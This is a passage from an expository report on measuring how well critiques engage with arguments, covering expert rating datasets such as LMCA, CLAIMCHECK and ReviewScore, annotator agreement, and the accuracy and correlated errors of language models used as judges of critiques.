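Vague critiques cause a related problem, because a knowledgeable rater can read a good objection into them. The approval-voting critique began with a correct point and followed it with an example so wrong that it made the point harder to understand. Raters disagreed about how much credit the opening deserved. The team noticed this problem particularly in critiques by language models, where a correct point sometimes seemed accidental because the next sentence showed no understanding of it. Simple objections are the easiest to read into a text, so the team suggests choosing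 positions that only a detailed critique could refute.

Raters also need to know how much background knowledge to assume. For example, one position is that choosing a deaf embryo in fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critic replies that an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody (a *person-affecting* view), and that the child from the deaf embryo would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this view intuitive, so the critique looks fairly strong at first. But philosophers have serious objections to the view, and a rater who considers them will give a lower score. The raters tried to strike a balance but didn't always agree on how much knowledge to assume.

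The housing dispute came from similar uncertainty about the author's knowledge, because a short position gives raters little evidence of which points the author had already considered. Longer positions that include background discussion would reduce both problems.

Raters also disagreed about how much detail a critic must supply to refute a position, and they sometimes misjudged by eye what proportion of a critique was correct, an error that was easy to fix. When their strength ratings fell roughly between 0.2 and 0.8 and differed by less than 0.3, they occasionally found no concrete reason for the difference, so a strength of 0.5 for one critique and 0.6 for another means little. Near the ends of the scale, even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had an explanation.

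### Limits of the ratings

The dataset depends heavily on Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. Oesterheld rated those 16. At least 782 critiques have only one rating. Checks by other raters show that Cooper's judgement isn't unusual within this group. But four of the six raters also developed the dataset, and the team accepts that different raters might have produced different results. Agreement with philosophers who didn't help write the rubric would be stronger evidence.

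Authorship is another complication. In one sample in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), a follow-up study on the same dataset, language models wrote 58 of the 100 critiques that experts rated at 0.1 or lower. A judge who recognised a language model's style and marked it down would therefore agree with the experts more often than the judge's understanding of the critiques warranted.

The team had also used model judges to filter these critiques before adding them to the dataset, so the weak ones that remained are somewhat more likely to be ones that models overrate. This makes them useful for testing a model judge but less representative of what language models ordinarily write.

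The follow-up study tested whether ratings depended on style by having critiques rewritten in different words. A model judge's ratings hardly changed, so the exact wording wasn't driving them. But some superficial features survive rewriting, such as the order of the points. The experiment also tested only a model's ratings, so it can't show whether the experts were reacting to style.

Too few positions have both good and bad critiques. In the first version, the ranking measure used 856 pairs of critiques from only 255 of the 442 positions. Adding more weak critiques doesn't help much. If a position has one excellent critique and nine hopeless ones, picking out the excellent one is what matters, but most of the possible pairs compare two hopeless critiques, and the tiny differences between them are mostly noise.

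The positions are also unlike most of the work that AI reviewers are given. Raters can judge an argument about freedom by reading the argument alone, but to judge how central a criticism of a scientific paper is, they may need to work out how an experiment in the appendix relates to a claim in the abstract. The rubric's definitions would still apply to scientific papers, but raters might agree at a different rate.

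Raters left few comments with their ratings. A centrality rating of 0.4 shows how much the rater thought was at stake, but usually not which claim they thought the critic was attacking. Two raters can both give 0.4 with different claims in mind, and their ratings will still count as agreement.

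## Experts' labels linking criticisms to claims and premises

Labels can supply some of the information that a centrality score leaves out. An annotator can mark the sentence that a criticism disputes, check whether the criticism's premises are true, or decide whether a question could weaken an argument. These tasks are narrower than rating how far a critique refutes a position, and researchers have built a dataset for each.

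### Linking a criticism to the claim it disputes

Ou and colleagues built the CLAIMCHECK dataset from reviews of papers that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejected in 2023 and 2024. They chose rejected papers because the public version of an accepted paper is the final one, not the one the reviewers read. From 1,575 reviews, they kept those that contained words such as "overclaim", "unsupported" or "convincing" and were about papers related to language processing, which left 60 reviews of 41 papers. The word filter probably selected reviews that are easier to link to claims than most, since a reviewer who writes "unsupported" usually has some claim in mind.

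The annotators were PhD students and researchers who co-wrote the study. They first highlighted passages in a review that seemed to dispute something the paper claimed, skipping complaints about unclear writing or missing citations. For each passage, they then chose the *target claims* from a list that GPT-4o had extracted from the paper, adding any the model had missed. Finally, they labelled the type of weakness and rated from 1 to 5 how subjective it was and how far they agreed with it.

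A claim is a target only if the passage clearly disputes it and the annotator can see this without appealing to any other claim. In one example from the instructions, a reviewer doubts that method X beats all the baselines, because the confidence intervals overlap. The target is the paper's claim that X beats the baselines on dataset A. Annotators leave out the paper's claim that three tables together show X to be effective for the whole task, because the overlap weakens it only by weakening the first claim. In another example, a reviewer objects that a paper claims robustness to realistic noise after testing only synthetic or simplified noise. The target is the claim about realistic noise. The paper's more modest claim that the method helped on the datasets it used is on the same subject, but it isn't a target because the reviewer hasn't disputed it.

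This rule gives each criticism a definite focus but leaves out whatever else depends on the disputed claim. In the memo, annotators would link A to claim 2 and B to claim 4. They wouldn't record that claims 3 and 5 depend on claim 2, so A and B would look equally important. Anyone using these labels to measure engagement would also have to map how the paper's claims support one another.

Annotators highlighted 168 passages that they thought might dispute a claim. Of these, 120 had at least one target claim and 48 had none. The instructions warn against hunting for a target, because a reviewer may have attributed a claim to the paper that it doesn't make. Some of the 48 may therefore be straw men, while others may just be too vague to link to a claim. Ou and colleagues left out criticisms of omissions, though they consider these valuable too, and perhaps even harder to find.

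### How often annotators chose the same claim

To test agreement, Ou and colleagues had five annotators choose targets for the same passages from five reviews. They compared each pair of annotators using F1, treating one annotator's choices as correct. If one chooses claims 3 and 7 and the other chooses only claim 7, F1 is 67 out of 100. The average over all pairs was 28.5, so two experts usually made different choices.

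The average rose to 45.8 when similar wording earned partial credit. Ou and colleagues measured similarity by *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Partial credit makes sense because papers often state their main result several times, so one annotator may mark the version in the abstract while another marks the same claim in the conclusion. But it also gives unrelated sentences some credit, because any two English sentences have some letters in common in the same order. Neither figure shows how many of the disagreements were harmless.

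After this test, only one annotator labeled each review. Each link in the main dataset is therefore one expert's judgment, and a second expert would often have chosen differently.

Agreement about the type of weakness varied greatly. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 for novelty, 0.52 for related work and 0.45 for insufficient evidence, but only 0.18 for contradictory evidence and 0 for clarity. Reviewers often write "unclear" when their complaint is about something other than clarity. For instance, "It is unclear whether method X differs from method Y" expresses a doubt about novelty. For the two 1-to-5 ratings, the paper's table gives an alpha of 0.13 for agreement with the weakness and 0.18 for subjectivity, while its text gives the reverse. Either way, the annotators hardly agreed about which criticisms were well founded.

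### Model results on CLAIMCHECK

Ou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1, which newer models have long since surpassed. The first task was to find the claims that a given weakness targets. All four models agreed with the annotators less than the annotators agreed with one another.

In the second task, a model received a weakness with its targets and had to label it and, if necessary, rewrite it to be more specific. The labels often agreed well with the annotators' labels, and o1 reached an alpha of 0.95 on novelty and 0.71 on insufficient evidence. The rewriting seldom helped. Two people compared 20 originals with each model's versions, and their most common verdict for every model was a tie. Some rewrites were only more polite, and others had lost the line numbers or quotations that showed which claim the reviewer meant.

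The third task is closest to writing a critique. The models were given a claim, told it had a weakness, and asked to find it. GPT-4o then compared each answer with what the reviewer had written about the same claim, and judged that more than 80% of the answers raised a different issue. A different issue may still be a real one, but when Ou and colleagues read the answers, they found that many were generic, such as a complaint that precise evidence was lacking, and that some denied the paper had discussed the claim at all. The models often wrote something like critique D even when they were told which claim to criticize.

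Nobody appears to have published a rerun of CLAIMCHECK with newer models. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey from October 2026, still describes it by its original tasks and counts. The closest later evidence is Ryu and colleagues' PaperCritic data, for which GPT-5.4 scored how directly each criticism challenged one of a paper's main claims. Its scores correlated with those of three experts at 0.61 on average, the same as the experts' correlation with one another. That task was easier because each paper had only three to six main claims to consider, but the result is still a good reason not to treat the CLAIMCHECK results as a limit on what current models can do.

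### Checking the premises of a criticism

Annotators can also begin with the criticism and ask whether the reviewer read the paper correctly. *ReviewScore* does this to find misinformed review points. A language model divides each review into questions, bare claims, and arguments (claims with reasons). People check this division, then rate from 1 to 5 whether the paper leaves each question unanswered and whether each bare claim is true. A point rated 1 or 2 counts as misinformed.

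Arguments are harder to rate because they can mix true and false premises. In a preliminary exercise, annotators who rated whole arguments often disagreed because they weighted the parts differently. The team therefore has a language model rebuild each argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, including any premises the reviewer left unstated. The model also translates the list into formal logic, and a separate program checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model tries again. Another check compares the rebuilt argument with what the reviewer wrote. The process took about three rounds on average, and people rated the results 4.47 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 2.91 when the model rebuilt arguments in a single step.

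One example comes from a review of ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching. The reviewer wrote that another method often beat ReAct alone and that the best systems combined the two, so ReAct by itself was slightly less impressive. The rebuilt argument lists these observations separately and adds a premise the reviewer left unstated, that if they are true, ReAct by itself is less impressive. An annotator can then accept the observations but reject the step from them to the conclusion.

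Rebuilding a reviewer's argument can also turn it into a straw man. Another reviewer described a way to choose prompt examples that uses fewer resources and said it would be interesting to see how well it worked. The single-step version changed this to a claim that the authors should have tried it. If an annotator had marked that claim false, the reviewer would have been blamed for something the model wrote. The version with repeated checks kept the milder conclusion.

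Because every rebuilt argument has to be logically valid, any fault in the reasoning ends up as a false premise. The conditionals that the model adds to make an argument valid are often trivial. The team combines the ratings of the premises in two ways. Under *logical conjunction*, one premise rated 1 or 2 is enough to make the whole argument misinformed. The alternative is a weighted average,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

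where $f_i$ is the rating of premise $i$ and $w_i$, from 0 to 2, is how far the premise is from being obvious to a computer science undergraduate. Suppose that three premises have ratings of 5, 5 and 2, and weights of 2, 0 and 1. Their weighted average is 4, so the argument passes, but under conjunction it fails.

Conjunction is the better rule if the argument needs every premise, but one annotator's mistake can then cause a sound criticism to be rejected. Averaging reduces the effect of such mistakes, but also of fatal errors in the argument. Weighting premises by importance would make more sense, but the team found importance difficult to measure. Obviousness is a poor substitute, because a reviewer's aside about an obscure earlier paper may be far from obvious and still contribute nothing to the criticism.

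Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours annotating reviews of 40 papers submitted between 2021 and 2023 to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed. People almost certainly wrote these reviews, so an AI reviewer that sometimes misreads a paper isn't necessarily worse than a human reviewer.

The rate also depends heavily on the threshold. In Ryu and colleagues' later data, 45% of the criticisms failed the test for correct premises. Criticisms also failed if their premises were uncertain. A language model scored the criticisms, and another had written more than a third of them. The difference between 15% and 45% is therefore not evidence that reviewing got worse.

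Three students rated each point in the *ReviewScore* data. Even after they rechecked their larger disagreements, the median alpha across the five groups of students was only 0.49 (range 0.25 to 0.66). The median was 0.55 for questions, 0.46 for arguments and 0.39 for bare claims. The team traced most of the disagreement to annotators whose research was less closely related to the papers.

Eight language models then tried to identify the misinformed points, with F1 scores from 0.38 to 0.48. Two scored zero on bare claims. One such claim was that a paper's findings were "somewhat trivial". The students rated it 3, 4 and 4, while two Claude models rated it 2 and explained why the findings mattered. They differed over values, and the reviewer had given no premise to check. Rebuilding arguments from their premises helped the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 was 0.14 when it rated whole arguments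 and 0.47 when it rated their premises and the team combined the results by conjunction.

*Peerify* (2026) describes a later test in which models decide whether a paper supports, partially supports or contradicts a reviewer's statement, or doesn't settle it. The best setups reached an average F1 of only 0.45 to 0.50 across the labels on statements that the paper could settle. Under the rules for labelling from the manuscript, the statement "the paper lacks comparison with baseline X" is supported if the paper omits the comparison. This label correctly records that the statement is true, but it would be the same whether or not the paper's conclusion needs the comparison.

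### Questions that could weaken an argument

The third kind of label applies to critical questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, had two small language models write 495 questions about 21 passages from American election debates and the BBC programme *Moral Maze*. They first removed the questions that weren't relevant to the passage:

| Fault | Questions |
|---|---|
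| Would fit any argument | 66 |
| Introduces a new topic or concept | 50 |
| Attacks a position that the speaker doesn't hold | 46 |
| Other, including text that isn't a question | 25 |

The question "What assumptions is the argument making?" has the first fault, as does D. When the prompt included a definition of critical questions, the share of these generic questions rose from zero to a third for one model and from 3% to 12% for the other. The definition mentions unmasking assumptions, which seems to have led the models to generate questions about what the assumptions were.

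Calvo Figueras and Agerri tried to match the remaining 308 questions to arguments that earlier researchers had marked in the passages. They then asked whether the answer to each matched question could make its argument less acceptable. In a trial of this test, two annotators had an agreement score of 0.65. Only 137 of the 495 questions, or 28%, counted as both relevant and valid. The true share is probably higher, because 117 relevant questions matched none of the marked arguments and so were never tested.

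Their larger dataset, which Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, describe, has almost 5,000 questions about 220 passages. Some came from templates based on theory and the others from a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers gave each question one of three labels:

- *Useful*: the answer could challenge one of the arguments in the text.
- *Unhelpful*: the question is valid but unlikely to challenge any of the arguments.
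- *Invalid*: the question can't challenge any of them, because it reasons badly, is unrelated, introduces new concepts, would fit any text or isn't critical.

Annotators had to give a reason whenever they didn't choose "useful". After three rounds of work on the guidelines, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.54. Overall, 61% of the questions were useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid.

In one passage, a speaker argues that money didn't go into industry because the form of capitalism in question wasn't producing "sufficient surpluses" in the developed world. Asking how anyone would define and measure sufficient surpluses counts as useful. Asking what the speaker means by "the developed world" counts as unhelpful, and asking whether the argument supports socialist policies counts as invalid. The first two questions both request a definition, but the argument depends on the surpluses and would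 hardly change if the developed world included a few more or fewer countries. The distinction between useful and unhelpful is therefore a rough version of the loss test. It is rough because a useful question need only challenge one argument, however minor, and the passages contain about three on average.

A useful question also needn't contain any evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of 11 models, averaging 57%. Many of its questions followed the template "What evidence supports the claim that…?", and it did well because it often put the right claim into the template. Cooper and colleagues' raters would give such a question almost no credit for strength. Both ways of scoring are reasonable, since a question can identify a weak point without showing that it is weak, but different models would probably do well under each.

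### Scoring questions against a reference list

Scoring new questions by hand is slow, so Calvo Figueras and Agerri compare them with the questions that people have already labelled. A program represents each question as a vector, a list of numbers that captures roughly what the question means. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is higher when the questions are closer in meaning. A new question $q$ takes the label of the most similar reference question $r$, provided that

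$$\max_r \cos(q, r) > 0.65.$$

A system writes three questions for each passage, and its score is the percentage that are useful. If no reference question is similar enough to a new question, the program can't evaluate it, and the question gets no credit until a person checks it.

The results of a 2025 competition show that this method penalises original questions. In *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*, Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025) scored 13 teams' questions automatically, then labelled the unmatched ones by hand.

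| System | Automatic score | Score after manual checks |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Alicante (winner) | 50.0 | 67.6 |
| COGNAC (second) | 61.8 | 62.7 |
| Better of two baselines | 52.0 | 52.9 |
| Nompt (last) | 29.4 | 38.2 |

Each system wrote 102 questions about 34 passages. The manual checks added 18 useful questions to the winner's total but only one to the runner-up's. The winner would have finished below a baseline on automatic scores alone. The top two teams finished five questions apart, so their order might easily change with different passages.

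Calvo Figueras and Agerri later added the teams' hand-checked questions to the reference list, bringing it to about 69 questions per passage. The kappa between automatic and human labels then reached 0.48 when vector similarity was used for matching, and 0.41 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was used. When models applied the guidelines without any reference questions, their kappa with human labels never exceeded 0.1. The automatic scores therefore depend almost entirely on earlier human judgements, and each new passage needs its own reference list.

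*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases et al., 2025) describes the winning system, in which one model writes eight questions and a second picks three. In tests with small open models, 59.3% of the chosen questions were useful, compared with 55.9% for a random choice. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5%, so the eight candidates nearly always included enough useful questions, but the second model picked them only slightly more often than chance. The 93.5% is probably too high, because the labels were automatic and a perfect selector would also pick questions wrongly labelled useful. The winning entry used GPT-4o in both roles, and it may have chosen better. For the small models, though, the gap is large enough that recognising a useful question was probably harder than writing one.

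Many systems also misjudged who was arguing for what. In one passage, Lester Holt, the moderator of a presidential debate, challenges Donald Trump, and many systems put further questions to Trump instead of questioning Holt's argument. In another, Hillary Clinton discusses an agreement without naming it, and many systems invented the missing information. The Nompt team designed its system to prevent both errors by hiding the speakers' names and writing questions only from extracted points. The system avoided the errors but finished last, so avoiding them evidently wasn't enough to produce questions that mattered.

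### The six critiques under each scheme

The table applies the three schemes to the memo. For the last column, each critique becomes a question, such as "Where did the test questions come from?" for critique A.

| Critique | Target claim in CLAIMCHECK | *ReviewScore* | Critical-question label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Questions came from the manual | Claim 2 | Not misinformed | Useful |
| B: Only 12 staff asked | Claim 4 | Not misinformed | Useful or unhelpful |
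| C: Assistant does err | None | Misinformed | Invalid |
| D: Be more thorough | None | Probably not misinformed | Invalid |
| E: 480 of 500 is not 96% | Claim 3 | Misinformed | Unhelpful |
| F: Cost of wrong answers | Probably excluded | Not misinformed | Useful or invalid |

None of the schemes reliably separates A from B. An annotator might call B unhelpful because so little depends on the staff's opinion, but B also fits the definition of "useful", since it could challenge the argument based on that opinion. The CLAIMCHECK links would separate the two only if someone also mapped the memo's argument.

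For D and E, checking premises gives almost the opposite of the results that a measure of engagement should give. D passes because it is too vague to be false, while E fails although it disputes a step that the conclusion depends on. This isn't a fault in the scheme, since *ReviewScore* aims to find misinformed criticisms, but it makes the share of well-informed criticisms unsuitable as a measure of engagement.

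F is the hardest case. A CLAIMCHECK annotator might read it as disputing claim 5 instead of skipping it as an omission. As a question, "What does a wrong answer cost?" could clearly challenge the argument. But the memo never mentions costs, and Calvo Figueras and Agerri count introducing a new concept as a ground for calling a question invalid. Their rule sensibly aims to stop models from bringing in topics that reflect the models' own biases, but applied strictly, it would exclude many attacks on unstated premises. A better rule would allow a new concept if the annotator can write down the premise that connects it to the argument.

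### Why annotators disagree

The agreement figures for the three schemes aren't comparable. CLAIMCHECK's 28.5 and 45.8 are F1 scores with no correction for chance, while *ReviewScore*'s 0.49 is an alpha and the critical-question dataset's 0.54 is a kappa. All of them are low enough to allow a lot of disagreement, which could mean that the schemes are poor or that experts really differ about what a criticism attacks and whether it matters.

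Some of the disagreement clearly comes from the annotation schemes. When a paper states one claim in three places, annotators can choose different sentences even when they agree about the criticism. Merging repeated claims before annotation would fix this. The *ReviewScore* results also suggest that choosing annotators who work on the paper's exact subject would help.

Ou and colleagues instead interpret the variation in their labels as typical of real reviewers, who also disagree about whether a weakness is valid. This explanation is plausible for their ratings of how well founded a criticism is, but less convincing for the target labels, because two people can disagree about whether a criticism succeeds and still agree on what it disputes.

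The preliminary work for *ReviewScore* provides the best evidence that importance itself is disputed. Three graduate students judged points from reviews of ten papers by their own criteria and explained their scores. Five complaints about the reviews were common. At least two students usually agreed when the complaint was that the paper already answered a question or that the reviewer had misunderstood the paper. Usually only one student complained that a point was minor, out of scope or unclear. Where one student called a point minor, the others considered it major. The team kept the first two criteria and dropped the other three, which made the labels more reliable but removed the criterion closest to the loss test.

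Later work suggests that the team needn't have given up on measuring importance. In the PaperCritic study, led by *ReviewScore*'s first author, Hyun Ryu, raters scored each criticism's severity on a four-point scale in relation to a specific main claim. Their severity scores were nearly as consistent as their scores for whether a criticism's premises were correct. The study used only three raters and seven papers, but it suggests that much of the earlier disagreement arose because the students had no shared definition of "minor" and no agreed claim to judge it against.

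## Language models as judges of critiques

LMCA's experts needed at least several minutes for each rating. Nobody can spend that long on every criticism that AI reviewers now produce, so researchers often use a *model judge*, a language model that rates critiques. For example, a model judge scored PaperCritic's 23,000 criticisms and produced some of the verdicts in King and Worthington's comparison of journal reviews. The value of such scores depends on how closely the judge agrees with experts and whether it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the critique.

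### From a prompt to a score

The simplest model judge is an ordinary chatbot with a suitable prompt. Cooper and colleagues give the model a position and a critique, ask how much of a problem the critique is for the position, and describe what ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1 mean. The model reasons step by step and ends with a number. This baseline prompt requires only an overall rating, so the model can give one without identifying which claims the critique attacks.

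A model's reasoning varies from run to run, and its rating can too, so researchers often run a judge several times and average the ratings or take a majority vote. A consistent judge can still be wrong, though. Ocampo and colleagues ran 12 open models three times each on pairs of arguments, and no model changed its answer in more than 7.75% of cases. But even the best model agreed only moderately with people about which argument was better (kappa 0.49), and the smaller models were more consistent but less accurate than the larger ones.

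Examples can also help the judge. To score a new critique of an LMCA position, Cooper and colleagues show the judge the rubric and the expert-rated critiques of the same position. They report that the judge's ratings are fairly accurate. The method needs some expert ratings for each position, though, so it can't help with a paper that nobody has reviewed yet.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a cheaper method that needs no written reasoning. Before a language model produces each word or piece of a word, it computes a probability for every possible next piece. The researchers ask for a single digit from 0 to 9, read off the probability $p(d)$ of each digit, and calculate the expected rating:

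$$\bar{d} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \, p(d).$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the digit 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 2, the expected rating is 6.8. Calculating it needs only one pass through the model and gives the same answer every time.

The researchers tested how this shortcut affects ranking error, which is about 0.17 for random ratings. Skipping the reasoning raised the error from 0.100 to 0.108 for Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, and from 0.050 to 0.065 for Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic. They approximated the quick rating for Opus 4.8 by averaging eight short answers, because Anthropic doesn't release the probabilities. The increase is small for Qwen, but a human checker has no reasoning to inspect when the model gives only a number.

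### How closely models match the LMCA experts

Cooper and colleagues tested about 40 models in 2025. The table gives the ranking errors of a few, measured against Cooper's ratings.

| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Each figure is uncertain by about 0.02 either way, so the order of adjacent models in the table means little. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is much too large to be noise, and the weakest models did about as well as chance. Newer and larger models were generally better judges. The team hadn't assumed they would be, because companies train models to please users and to respect widely accepted ideas, and either kind of training might have made them worse at philosophy.

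Giving models extra "thinking" before they answered made little difference. It lowered Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The team's best guess is that companies train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the skill didn't carry over. Both models had instructions to reason step by step in their answers even without the extra thinking, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning is useless to a judge.

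GPT-5 still agreed with the human raters less closely than they agreed with each other. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated, the average distance from Cooper's first ratings was 0.139 for Oesterheld and 0.208 for GPT-5. Most models were also poor at assigning absolute scores. Only a few had a lower mean squared error than a baseline that gave every critique the dataset's average score.

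These results are now out of date. In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues published the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines LMCA (60% of the total) with a test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent (20%) and a test of decision theory (20%). Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so at least 33.6 of a possible 60 came from LMCA. Opus 5 therefore scored at least 56 out of 100 on LMCA, where the estimated ceiling is about 85.

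The team described the best LMCA score as well below that ceiling. Scores on the index had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to saturate around August 2027. Companies have released stronger models since August, so the gap is probably smaller now.

A high LMCA score is weaker evidence about engagement than it looks, because a judge could give a critique the right overall rating while misjudging what it attacks. Cooper and colleagues also suspect that a judge could do well by picking up patterns in the dataset, such as the fact that the team's own long critiques are nearly always strong.

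### A bad critique that Opus 4 rated highly

One of Opus 4's largest errors concerned an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

A critic objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

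The experts are right, because premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks. Someone who rejects all of morality can accept that report. Even if she believed that Bertie ought to rob a bank, it wouldn't follow that he ought to. The moral claim is in premise 2, since anyone who accepts it has to accept all her beliefs, including her moral ones. Another critique in the dataset makes this point, and the same experts gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

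Opus 4 wrote that premise 1 describes a belief and is grammatically descriptive, which is nearly a complete reply to the critic. But it then said that the premise "smuggles in" moral content, called this a well-known fallacy, and gave the critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. It never checked whether premise 1 could be true and the conclusion false. It was probably misled by how closely the bad critique resembles the good one. Both attribute a hidden "ought" to the argument and differ only about where it is. A judge that recognises the type of objection without checking that it fits the argument will accept both.

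Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a conclusion without much reasoning. Putting rated examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors.

Opus 4 and all three experts gave the bad critique a centrality of 1. They agreed on how much the critic's point mattered but disagreed about whether the critic had shown it. Opus 4's centrality score was therefore right as a measure of engagement, though its overall rating would have hidden this. No published LMCA result shows how often models get centrality right, because the team scores them only on centrality multiplied by strength.

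### Training a judge on expert ratings

If models can already tell good critiques from bad ones but often don't, a little training might make a large difference. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested this by adding a small set of adjustable weights to Qwen 3.6-27B and training them to move the digit probabilities towards the expert's rating.

They couldn't simply reward the right expected rating. A model could get an expected rating of 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, which would be a strange way to call a critique mediocre. They instead turned each expert rating $\mu$ into a bell curve over the ten digits and trained the model to match it:

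$$q(d) \propto e^{-(d-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum_{d=0}^{9} q(d) \log p(d).$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve, which penalizes small errors much less than large ones. This is reasonable when the experts themselves are unsure whether a critique deserves a 5 or a 6.

The trained judge beat the untrained one on unseen critiques in all five splits of the data into training and test sets. It closed about half of the untrained judge's gap to Opus 4.8 and often did as well as Sonnet 4.5. Longer training could have improved it further. On one split, three rounds of training cut the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.076, and twelve rounds on fewer critiques cut it to 0.053.

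Most of the improvement came from bad critiques. The next table covers the 100 critiques in one test set that experts rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the critique | Number | Untrained judge's average | Untrained judge gave 0.9 or more | Trained judge gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The researchers offer two explanations for the difference between 29% and 10%. The untrained judge may have treated fluency or confidence, both common in language models' writing, as signs of quality. Or the difference may be a side effect of Cooper and colleagues' filtering, which favoured model-written critiques that model judges overrate. The researchers consider the filtering effect fairly weak because nobody chose the critiques specifically to mislead Qwen.

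The averages in the table suggest that neither explanation accounts for most of the problem. The untrained judge gave worthless critiques by humans an average of 0.62, which is already far too high, and gave those by a language model only 0.10 more. It was mainly too lenient towards bad critiques in general. Training that only made the judge harsher would also have lowered its scores, so the two zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem. The ranking error is better evidence, because harshness alone doesn't change which of two critiques ranks higher.

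The researchers tested the first explanation by running the judge on rewritten critiques and on Mandarin translations. If the judge had learned to recognise the wording of bad critiques, its advantage should have disappeared when the wording changed. It kept its advantage on the rewrites. In Mandarin, it did worse than the untrained judge on two of the five splits, but on the split with twelve rounds of training, its error fell to 0.055, almost the same as in English.

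Rewriting the critiques hardly changed even the untrained judge's ratings, so exact wording can't explain why it overrated the bad ones. A confident tone or a tidy structure might still explain it.

### When the judge shares the critic's faults

Suppose a model writes critique D, which asks for a more thorough evaluation, and then scores it. A model that tends to write such requests may also tend to rate them highly. A high score would then reflect that tendency and provide very little evidence that D engages the memo. Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two models have different tendencies.

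In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers have quite similar habits. They had AI agents review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and compared the results with the human reviews. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with the human scores. Their reviews of a single paper also resembled one another more than human reviews did, and this effect was stronger when only the weaknesses and questions were compared. Some of the similarity came from questions that would fit any paper. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

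This doesn't prove that the AI reviewers were wrong where they agreed. Baumann and colleagues also compared the human and AI scores with the conference's decisions on 8,015 papers. The average human score was higher for an accepted paper than for a rejected one 82% of the time, while the average AI score was higher 71% of the time. But the people who made those decisions had access to the human reviews, which gives the human scores an advantage. Disagreement among human reviewers also partly explains the low correlation between AI and human scores.

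Baumann and colleagues' central objection is about how errors combine. Human reviewers make plenty of mistakes, but they make different ones, which partly cancel when a committee puts the reviews together. Mistakes that several models share don't cancel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a number on this for a panel of ten model judges that chose the better of two answers. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

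$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.206, so ten judges were worth about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same sort would hardly help, since the formula can never give more than $1/\rho$, or about five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) is even less encouraging, as its title indicates.

Both results concern judges in general, and the correlation might be higher or lower among judges that rate critiques. The results are still a good reason to distrust a unanimous panel of models, especially if one of them wrote the critique.

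### Checks on a model judge

The usual first precaution is to take the judge from a different *family*, a group of models that share a developer or an underlying design. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models from the same developer had more errors in common, which supports this precaution. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. The precaution is worth taking, but it removes only some of the shared errors. It may also become less effective as models improve, because accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones.

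Judges with quite different designs can also fail on the same items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a cheaper kind of judge called a decision model. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when instructed to avoid the overly literal reading that Jev's developer warns about. This might be because of shared training, or because the human raters followed conventions they never wrote down. If the raters did follow unwritten conventions, the models' shared "errors" would partly be faults in the instructions. A person has to look at the disputed items to tell which explanation is right.

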